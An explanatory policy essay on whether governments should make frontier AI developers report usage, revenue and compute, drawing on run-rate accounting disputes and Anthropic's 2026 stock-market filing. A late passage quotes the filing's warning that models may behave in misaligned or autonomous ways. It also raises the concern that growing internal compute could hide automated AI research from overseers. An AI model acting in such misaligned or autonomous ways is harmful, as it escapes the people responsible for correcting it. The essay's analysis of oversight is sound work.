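# Should governments require frontier AI developers to report usage, revenue and compute?

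## The figures in question and what overseers could do with them

Mandatory scale reporting would require the developers of the most advanced AI models to report how much people use those models, how much money the developers earn and how much computing power they run. The full proposal also calls for standard units, so that readers can compare companies, and an outside audit. The companies concerned include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and the rocket company SpaceX, which owns the Grok model. Outsiders currently piece the figures together from company announcements, stock-market filings and leaks to the press.

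A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the term more precisely, by the computing power used in training, by revenue or by both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition based on danger, reserving the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Much of the dispute over reporting comes from the difference between these two approaches, since a company's size is easier to measure than the danger of its models.

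### What developers would report

Deployment scale means how much people use a model. A company can measure it by counting users, business customers, sessions (single stretches of use) or tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and the usual unit of billing). These measures can rank developers differently. A developer with a few thousand business customers whose software agents run all night may process more tokens than a rival with many millions of casual users.

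Accounting rules cover revenue, but the number in headlines is often run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $4 billion in its best month can quote a run-rate of $48 billion even if it has never earned that much in a year. OpenAI uses a more elaborate method. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, it combines the money from active subscriptions over a month or a quarter with a yearly projection of customers' usage. Developers can also report sales through partners in two ways. If a cloud company sells $100 worth of access to a model and keeps $20, the developer's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80, so anyone comparing two developers has to know which figure each one reports.

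Compute is computing power, and people measure it as arithmetic operations performed, chips in use or electricity drawn. Converting between these measures is difficult because an idle chip performs no operations but still counts as a chip. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two public sets of guidelines for such accounting, one from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and described the choice of which activities to count as unresolved. A developer that ran ten failed experiments before the training run that worked could defensibly report one run or all eleven. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), refers to "nameplate compute". If the phrase works as it does for power stations, it means the machines' rated capacity, regardless of how much they were used.

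How reliable such figures are depends on whether companies must report them and whether anyone checks them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, considered voluntary requests lighter and more flexible than legal ones, but dependent on goodwill and open to selection bias, because companies decide how much to hand over. As a model for compulsory reporting, they used the British statistics office, which can require businesses to answer its surveys. In an audit, an outside party also checks the reported figures against underlying records, which for an AI developer might be billing data, server logs and electricity bills. Stock-market rules do not guarantee an audit of every figure. The accounts in SpaceX's quarterly report are labelled "unaudited", as American quarterly accounts normally are.

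Companies can disclose the figures publicly or report them confidentially to a government body that may not publish them company by company. A rule that the US government proposed in September 2024 would have required confidential quarterly notifications of large training runs and computing clusters. The legal database AGORA summarises it under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, though Stein and colleagues warned that commercial interests and public safety can conflict where governments have promised full confidentiality.

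Investors are another possible audience. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI oversight on the SEC's system for reporting companies, which must file regular accounts whether or not their shares trade on an exchange. These companies must disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This standard is workable and has decades of case law behind it, but it is designed for investors. A shift of computing power into risky research might matter a great deal to a safety regulator but have little effect on next quarter's earnings.

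### From a figure to a change in conduct

Disclosure improves oversight only if four things happen in order. The developer must report a figure accurately. Someone with the power to act on it must read it. That person must then make a different decision than they would have made without it, such as opening an inquiry, applying a stricter rule, refusing a contract or selling shares. Finally, the developer must change its behavior as a result.

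Stein and colleagues pointed out that requesting and analysing data takes staff time, and that an agency must already know a fair amount to ask for the right data. Their evidence from other industries suggests that collection alone achieves little. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals tie it to standard corrective actions. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level data on medicines with doctors' observations, and it can respond by adding a warning label or, in the extreme case, taking the drug off the market. Accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, which is consistent with follow-up being responsible for much of the reduction.

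Investors can use disclosures to put pressure on AI developers without any regulator. According to Strauss and colleagues, good disclosure lets markets reward companies that manage AI well with cheaper capital and punish those that manage it poorly. This works if investors see the risk as a risk to their money. Shareholders have little reason to act on harm to people outside the company if the company will never have to pay for it.

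The argument for giving governments this information predates the current proposals. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for "regulatory visibility" into frontier AI. They described four ways to get it: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They cited the American securities law of 1934 as a precedent for compulsory reports, though a footnote acknowledged criticism of mandatory disclosure. They wanted regulators to collect only clearly necessary information, because adversaries might steal it. Their focus, however, was mostly on how companies develop and assess their models, not on user counts or sales.

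Stein and colleagues argued that tests before release cannot fully predict what a model will do in the world, because harm depends on who uses it, with what tools and for what purpose. They therefore wanted governments to link information from after release that is usually kept apart: which industries have adopted a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what has gone wrong. The first item on their list of data that governments could request was total users and total inference volume (the amount of work that models do in answering requests). They wrote that this data would help in deciding where to direct research, but that it is coarse and a survey might do instead.

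### Five uses for the figures

The most straightforward use of these figures is to decide which companies a law covers. A threshold is the level of revenue, users or compute above which a legal duty applies, and someone has to know which companies exceed it. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would base its threshold on a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, annual revenue and research spending, and would exempt small firms by revenue or research spending. European law uses the number of users for large online platforms. In these cases, crossing the threshold triggers the duty without anyone having to persuade an official. However, if developers choose their own counting method, a company near the threshold can choose one that keeps it below.

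Usage figures also let overseers turn incident counts into rates. Suppose two developers each report 500 incidents in a quarter, one over 10 million sessions and the other over 1 billion. Without the session counts, the two look identical. With them, overseers can see that the smaller service had one incident per 20,000 sessions, a rate 100 times higher than the larger service's one per 2 million. The need for usage figures is somewhat urgent because lawmakers are considering mandatory incident reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, an American bill described by PYMNTS, would require AI companies to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents.

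Rates still need careful handling. The 500 are reported incidents, and a company that looks harder will find more. Stein and colleagues noted that a duty to publish misuse statistics may encourage companies to detect less misuse. A session may be a ten-second question or an agent's full day of work, so the two developers could rank differently on a rate per token. The raw count, which is the same for both developers in this example, describes the burden on the public, so a regulator might prefer it when deciding whether to inspect at all. To decide which company to inspect, the regulator would want the rate, because it describes the product.

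Compute figures could reveal that a developer is devoting more of its computing capacity to internal work, which user and revenue figures cannot show. That work can include internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including for AI research. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies use models internally before releasing them and might never release some of them widely, so a model could have large effects before the public sees it. If a developer devoted 70 of its 100 units of compute to customers one year and 80 of 200 the next, its sales might show modest growth while the compute not serving customers quadrupled from 30 units to 120. An overseer who saw that would have good reason to ask what the 120 units were doing. They might be training a new model, running automated research or waiting for a power connection. To notice the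 change, the overseer would need a breakdown of compute by purpose as well as the total, and a rule for classifying work that serves both customers and research.

Dependence on a single supplier is a different problem, closer to what bank and energy regulators worry about. Strauss and colleagues proposed that companies' annual filings describe their reliance on outside model providers, critical data sources or a single cloud vendor, and that sudden loss of access to an outside model count as a reportable event when it materially affects the business. They also wanted machine-readable labels on the main items, so that analysts could spot patterns across firms that no single report would show. Frontier developers also share suppliers. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google while running its own competing model, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit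 as public company*. A fault or dispute at one supplier could therefore affect several developers at once. Overseers would need usage by industry, because a national total of users would not reveal these dependencies, but Stein and colleagues expected companies to object that such data shows competitors where the gaps in the market are.

The last use of these figures is to check what companies claim. In October 2026, AI stocks fell after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). In early December, the press reported that growth had stalled (for example, Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Landymore, relying on unnamed sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, put annualized revenue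 at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. If OpenAI had published an audited figure with a fixed definition, investors would not have had to infer its revenue from leaks. But most of the benefit would have gone to those investors, and a regulator concerned with dangerous models would have learned little from the figure.

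### Size is not danger

The main doubt about the proposal is that none of these figures measures how dangerous a model is. A model with a few hundred users inside a laboratory may be able to help design a pathogen, while a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may mostly help with homework. Compute comes closest, since more of it in training tends to produce a more capable model. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues treated it only as an initial filter, because better data or algorithms can reach the same performance with less. Some lawmakers have drawn the same conclusion. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and would give the federal government access to such models.

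Strauss and colleagues take the opposite view. They prefer to start from AI's effects on a company's operations, customers and results, which courts and investors can recognise, rather than from measures of capability, which they consider abstract. This approach seems right for ordinary failures, such as a model that misprices loans, but much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a dangerous ability doesn't affect anyone's accounts until somebody uses it.

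A better defence of the figures is that they measure exposure. If a test finds that a model gives harmful medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, an overseer also needs the number of conversations to estimate how many people receive that advice. This defence works for harms that grow with use, but not for those a single user can cause. It is also weaker for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because the developer can't count use on other people's machines.

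### Which developers are listed

How much outsiders can already learn about a developer depends heavily on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange, and new listings had changed the position considerably by December 2026. SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic joined Nasdaq on November 19, and its filing opened its accounts to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called its initial public offering the largest in history.

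A company can be publicly listed without showing clearly how its AI business is doing. SpaceX reports Grok, the social network X and the computing capacity it leases to others as one segment, whose revenue, by Gerut's account, rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in a single quarter. That total does not show how much Grok earned. SpaceX also says it is evaluating a combination with the carmaker Tesla, which would put the AI figures into a still larger set of accounts. Google's AI work is part of Alphabet, and Meta's is part of a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Both companies have long filed with the SEC, but Strauss and colleagues found only nine AI-related event filings from Alphabet and twelve from Meta between November 2022 and September 2025.

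OpenAI is still private. It submitted draft listing papers in June, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026), but the public cannot read them because the filing is confidential. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing and gave AI safety as the reason, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). By December 1 the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

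## What AI companies publish voluntarily

In April 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published financial accounts, although both were preparing to sell shares to the public. That month, the two companies argued over one of the revenue figures in circulation.

### A dispute over $8 billion

Just after Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was above $30 billion, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that the figure was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is". She was objecting to how Anthropic counts the revenue it shares with cloud companies, according to Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*.

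The correction was large enough to change which company was ahead. OpenAI's run rate was around $25 billion shortly before the memo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which is below Anthropic's uncorrected figure of $30 billion but above the corrected $22 billion.

A few days earlier, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) had applied the same $8 billion to OpenAI instead. It reported that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its own run rate if it counted sales the way Anthropic does. That would leave Anthropic at $30 billion and raise OpenAI to as much as $33 billion. Both versions put OpenAI ahead by about $3 billion, but one adjusts Anthropic's sales and the other OpenAI's, and it would be quite a coincidence if both adjustments were correct and came to the same amount.

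### Who made the sale

Both companies sell access to their models directly and through cloud companies, which rent computing power to businesses. For example, a firm with an Amazon account can buy Claude through Amazon, which collects the payment, keeps a share and passes the rest to Anthropic. Accountants then have to decide which company made the sale.

A company is the principal in a sale if it controls the product until the customer receives it. It is an agent if it only arranges for someone else to supply the product. When a hotel rents out a $200 room through a booking website, the hotel is normally the principal and records $200 of revenue, while the website is the agent and records only its commission.

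Sales of AI models are harder to classify. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna said the classification depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, so it records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a selling cost. For sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal and records only what Microsoft passes on, which Albergotti put at 20 cents of each dollar.

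American accounting rules can allow both treatments because they depend on the details of each contract and on a judgment about control. McKenna said even "two companies with the same business model" can reach different conclusions. OpenAI's reporting is not always the more conservative of the two. It also pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and The Decoder reported that it states its revenue before that deduction. A $100 sale that OpenAI makes directly therefore counts as $100, though $20 goes to Microsoft.

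The table below follows a $100 sale through a cloud partner. For Anthropic, it uses the average share that Amazon and Google kept in 2025, about 16%. Reuters calculated that share from Anthropic's draft prospectus, according to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| | Anthropic, as it reports | Anthropic, if it reported net | OpenAI, through Azure |
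|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Cloud company keeps | $16 | $16 | $80 |
| Developer records as revenue | $100 | $84 | $20 |
| Developer records as a selling cost | $16 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer has left | $84 | $84 | $20 |

Anthropic has $84 left under either method, so the choice of method changes its revenue but not its profit. The choice matters far more for OpenAI because Microsoft keeps much more of each sale.

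These figures make it possible to check the memo. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the two companies kept about $351 million, just under 8 percent of Anthropic's total. Taking 8 percent off a $30 billion run rate removes about $2.4 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar estimate of 6 to 10 percent. The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud companies had grown from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024, so it may have been higher still by April 2026. But even if every sale had gone through a cloud company and those companies had kept 16 percent, the reduction would have been only $4.8 billion.

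Dresser's $8 billion was far too high unless the cloud companies' terms had become much more expensive in a few months. She may have assumed that Anthropic had $10 billion of cloud sales and kept only 20 cents of each dollar, as OpenAI does. This is a guess, but it would explain why the number matches the one Albergotti reported for OpenAI. Dresser, a senior executive at Anthropic's closest competitor, appears to have overstated the correction about threefold, and a regulator relying on press reports would probably have been no more accurate.

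Anthropic did not change its method. OpenAI was still telling investors in June that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions, 龙 wrote, and Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting standards. Anthropic's stock-market filing, which became public in October, still recorded cloud sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Gross revenue is probably more useful than net revenue to overseers who want to know how much people use a model, because it includes everything customers spend on the model, whichever company records the sale. OpenAI's method excludes from its revenue four-fifths of what its Azure customers spend, so a regulator comparing the two developers by revenue would underestimate how widely businesses use OpenAI's models. Investors have more reason to prefer net revenue, because it is closer to what the developer keeps.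 A reporting rule could require both.

### How a run rate is calculated

The dispute was about which sales to count. The other half of a run rate is the multiplication, and here the two companies were closer together. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whom Willison (2026) quotes, obtained Anthropic's formula from a person familiar with the matter:

Run rate = 13 × (usage-based sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

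Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. Four-week periods also have the advantage of always containing the same number of weekends, when businesses use the models less. In an invented example, $2 billion of usage-based sales in four weeks is multiplied by 13 to give $26 billion, and $333 million a month in subscriptions is multiplied by 12 to give about $4 billion, for a total run rate of $30 billion. The multiplication magnifies anything unusual in the period. If one customer spends $100 million on a large job in those four weeks, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even if that customer never comes back.

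The Decoder reported that OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. Landymore later gave a slightly different account, in which OpenAI measures subscriptions over a month or a quarter. OpenAI may have changed its definition, or the reports may be imprecise, and no rule requires the company to say which.

If sales are steady, the run rate equals the past year's revenue. If sales grow by 10 percent a month, it is about 1.6 times the past year's revenue, and at 20 percent a month, about 2.3 times. Anthropic's run rate was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, about twice its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. Anthropic has since grown faster, and by July 2026 its run rate had reached $65 billion. Figures from its October filing, reported in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*,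 imply revenue of about $19.7 billion in the twelve months to June, less than a third of that run rate.

For a company growing this fast, the annual figure is badly out of date, so it is not a sounder measure than the run rate. In July 2026, a law with a threshold based on the previous calendar year's revenue would have treated Anthropic as a company with $4.6 billion in sales, when it was selling at about fourteen times that rate.

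Anthropic's leaked run rates also turned out to be fairly accurate as annualized figures. The company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was $46.2 billion, close to the run rate of about $47 billion reported in May. Albergotti had warned that leaked numbers hardly ever match what companies report once they go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures would pass an audit by one of the four largest accounting firms. These doubts were reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's run rates were more accurate than they suggested. Outsiders could confirm this only after securities law had required the company to disclose its accounts. OpenAI's figures have not yet been checked in this way.

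These numbers are also not quite voluntary disclosures. The $65 billion came from an unnamed source, and The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not published it. Investors who received figures privately knew more than the public, which got one headline number without the information needed to interpret it. Rolfes said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that before the filing, outsiders still lacked audited earnings, profit margins, cash flow and any measure of how much revenue came from the largest customers.

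### Weekly and monthly users

Companies publish user counts more openly, usually as good news. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on September 29, 2026. On October 28, Google's parent, Alphabet, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one is weekly and the other is monthly.

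A weekly count includes everyone who used the product at least once in seven days, and a monthly count includes everyone who used it at least once in about thirty. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Alphabet's announcement that Gemini has 1 billion monthly users is therefore compatible with anywhere from about 230 million users in a typical week, if they all open the app once a month, to 1 billion, if they all use it every week.

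OpenAI must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, because anyone who uses a product in a given week has also used it in that month. That puts it ahead of the Gemini app if both companies define a user in the same way, but they may not. A company can count accounts, devices or its best estimate of separate people, and it can decide whether opening an app without typing anything counts as use. The Gemini figure also covers only the app, while Google builds the same family of models into its search engine and office software. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above the search results is exposed to the model's mistakes but may not be counted among the app's billion users.

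To estimate how many people a fault might reach, an overseer would need companies to count users over the same period, define a user the same way and list the products included. None of this is technically difficult, and companies that count monthly users can almost certainly count weekly ones from the same logs. But each company has a reason to publish whichever number looks better.

### What the companies' own usage studies leave out

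OpenAI and Anthropic have both published research on what people do with their models, which headcounts do not show. This research is much more detailed than the companies' announcements. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of conversations by topic. By July 2025 users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations.

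The study covered ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it left out companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products. That kind of use can involve far more automation and far less human attention. The *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports that Anthropic began in February 2025, covers some of it. The index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks that make up different occupations, and the September 2025 edition added a sample of traffic from business customers' software. But the index mostly reports shares. It gives the proportion of conversations that concerned computer programming, for example, but not how many conversations there were, so the number of programming conversations could rise even as their share fell.

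The two studies can't be combined either, because they use different categories and samples. Both are mainly about economic use and were not designed to count how often a model gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone commit fraud, which is what an overseer would most like to know. The companies chose the questions, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the underlying conversations.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, is the closest thing to an outside measure of these gaps. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes the 2024 version as 100 yes-or-no indicators, a third of them about what happens after a model's release. Seven indicators covered the model's impact, including whether the developer disclosed how many applications used the model, which industries and countries they were in, and how many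 people they affected.

Average scores then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had changed the indicators, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the compute used in training, and the use and impact of their models after release. Mandatory scale reporting would cover compute and usage figures, which most developers had chosen not to publish even though they had been free to do so for years.

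### Proposals for regular usage reports

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI companies should regularly publish reports on harmful output, as social media companies already did for harmful content. For each kind of harm, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, report how often users encountered it, and assess how well its safeguards and enforcement worked. The reports would cover deliberate misuse (such as fake sexual images of real people), harm to users who rely on wrong answers about law or medicine, and unrequested offensive or defamatory content.

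Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object to the cost, and answered that a report needs only frequencies, which a company can estimate from a small sample. For example, software could pick out the conversations about medicine, and an expert could then judge whether the answers were right.

Random sampling works well for measuring common harms but not rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains bad medical advice, a random sample of 100,000 will include about 100 cases, and the estimate will usually be within 20 percent of the true rate. But if one conversation in 10 million helps somebody plan an attack, a sample of the same size has a 99 percent chance of containing no cases. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users, each having ten conversations a week, would still produce 1,200 such cases every week. Finding them requires searching all traffic for that particular danger, which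 is more intrusive than a statistical report.

In 2024 Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that policymakers were regulating AI without knowing which feared harms were happening. He wanted companies to publish summary statistics on use in high-risk fields such as health care and education, and experts in those fields to advise on what to include. Early that year, Google had stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after researchers found that leading chatbots often got them wrong. Nicholas pointed out that people outside Google couldn't judge whether the ban blocked more misinformation than useful answers unless they knew how many people had been asking Gemini about elections.

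The most serious objection is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and use them for therapy, and employees paste in confidential business documents. Nicholas accepted that giving researchers such conversations without users' knowledge could be a grave violation, and that fear of exposure might discourage people from using AI in ways that help them. He proposed matching the safeguard to the data. Summary statistics carry little privacy risk. Users can also choose to donate their own conversations, although those who volunteer may not be typical. Direct access to conversation logs is the most dangerous option. He wanted companies to test it with controlled environments and techniques that protect individuals' privacy, though he conceded that these might not be enough.

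Commercial secrecy raises a similar problem. Nicholas cited researchers who spent $300 training a competing model on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They estimated that it performed about 90 percent as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That is a strong reason not to release conversations in bulk, but it has little bearing on totals, such as the number of conversations in a month, because competitors can't train a model on them. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the worry that usage statistics would help competitors build similar products. They replied that the market was too concentrated anyway, so consumers would gain even if individual companies lost.

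Both objections are therefore much weaker against reports of users, revenue and compute than against access to conversations. They become somewhat stronger when the figures are detailed. Two unnamed customers reportedly each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and a breakdown of usage by industry and country could reveal what one of them was doing. Government statistical offices handle this problem by withholding any figure based on too few businesses.

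Nicholas acknowledged that companies can be vague about their methods in summary reports and shape the reports to serve their own interests. He still asked governments mainly to encourage such reports, by adding usage information to companies' existing voluntary commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted lawmakers to require the reports if companies did not produce them on their own.

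## Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC on Form S-1, describing its business, accounts and risks. SEC staff review the form and can ask for more information, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for the third quarter. Almost all of Anthropic's business is developing and selling AI models, so the two documents are a good test of what existing securities law can make a frontier developer disclose.

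### Revenue, profits and a $104 billion loss

Anthropic reported revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. As Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, auditors had checked the 2025 accounts but not the 2026 ones. About 88 percent of this revenue was therefore unaudited. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from his earlier coverage. The operating loss for 2025 comes from Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

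| Period | Audited | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | Yes | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| 2026, first quarter | No | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| 2026, second quarter | No | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| 2026, third quarter | No | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Even unaudited figures in a registration statement are much more reliable than leaks, because investors can sue a company that sells them shares using seriously misleading figures. An audit covers the financial statements, which leave out some figures that would interest an overseer. For example, auditors don't normally check customer counts. Anthropic reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and that about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million.

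Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without the donation charge, which involved no cash, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The headline net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104.0 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly traced $94.3 billion of it to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and will be repaid in shares. If those shares rise in value to $1 billion, the company owes the investor $900 million more than before, and accountants record the increase as a loss. This loss comes only from the rise in the company's value, and no cash leaves the company.

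This distinction matters somewhat to a safety overseer, because a developer running out of money may be tempted to rush a release. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Someone who saw only the $104 billion might wrongly conclude that the company was running out of money.

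### How $9 billion and $4.6 billion can both be right

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, roughly double its audited revenue for the year. The run rate had been $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The filing gives enough quarterly detail to check whether the run rate and the audited revenue are consistent.

Anthropic's revenue was about $0.38 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $0.79 billion in the second and $1.38 billion in the third. Subtracting these from the year's total leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter, or $8.2 billion a year. But a run rate uses only the most recent weeks, and sales were still rising within the quarter. They had grown by 48 percent since the third quarter, or roughly 14 percent a month. At that pace, December's sales would have been about $770 million, or $9.2 billion a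 year.

The run rate fits the audited accounts well. It describes December alone, while the audited figure averages December with January, when Anthropic was selling perhaps a sixth as much. This check assumes smooth growth, and no auditor has certified the run rate. Anthropic left its end-of-October 2026 run rate blank in both versions of the filing.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish accounts every quarter, so a regulator can estimate its annual revenue by multiplying the latest quarter's figure by four instead of relying on the company's own formula. The estimate will be slightly out of date when sales are growing quickly, but anyone can reproduce it and use the same method for other listed companies.

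### Compute measured in dollars

Anthropic also left its total compute commitments blank in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Using contracts described elsewhere in the filing, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, estimated the total at as much as $750 billion, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated it at roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total includes contracts signed after September, and the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose by $6.8 billion between the two versions of the filing.

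Investors need this number because Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers buy. But it is a poor measure of compute. The payments are spread over about two decades, so readers can't tell from the total how many chips Anthropic was running in November 2026. The price of compute also varies. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, so the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter bought less than it would have under a long contract.

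Physical units avoid this problem, and Anthropic has used them. The confidential draft that Reuters obtained in September described long-term commitments of more than $417 billion, covering 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

A safety overseer would probably be most interested in how compute spending is split between serving customers and research. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future ones. By those figures, research took 80 percent of the total.

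The true share may be somewhat lower, because the $9.7 billion may include salaries or other research costs. Compute costs were 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter and had risen 64 percent since the first, which implies a total of about $8.9 billion for the half-year rather than $12.1 billion. Even with the smaller total, nearly three-quarters of the compute spending went on something other than serving customers. A breakdown like this would alert an overseer to growing internal use, and Anthropic had to produce it because accounting rules separate the cost of sales from the cost of research. But the $9.7 billion figure does not separate the training of new models from automated research by copies of Claude.

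### Warnings about the models

Companies selling shares must also describe the main risks to investors. In its summary of 18 risks, Anthropic warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". It also warned that there might be no single insurer able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Lawyers draft these passages broadly, partly to protect the company if something goes wrong later, so a listed risk is weak evidence that the company expects it.

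In a more specific addition in November, Anthropic wrote that, by its own estimates, it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and Rijo reported that meeting it would trigger additional safety rules. Anthropic thus disclosed important information about internal deployment to the public in a document written for investors.

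Securities law can therefore lead companies to disclose facts that matter for safety when those facts also matter to the business. But the passage did not quantify how much AI was speeding up the research, and Anthropic chose the wording. Mowshowitz, who had read the October version closely, thought the company was playing down the danger considerably to look like a normal business.

### What the law counts as material

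What a company must tell investors depends largely on materiality, the reasonable-investor test that the US Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

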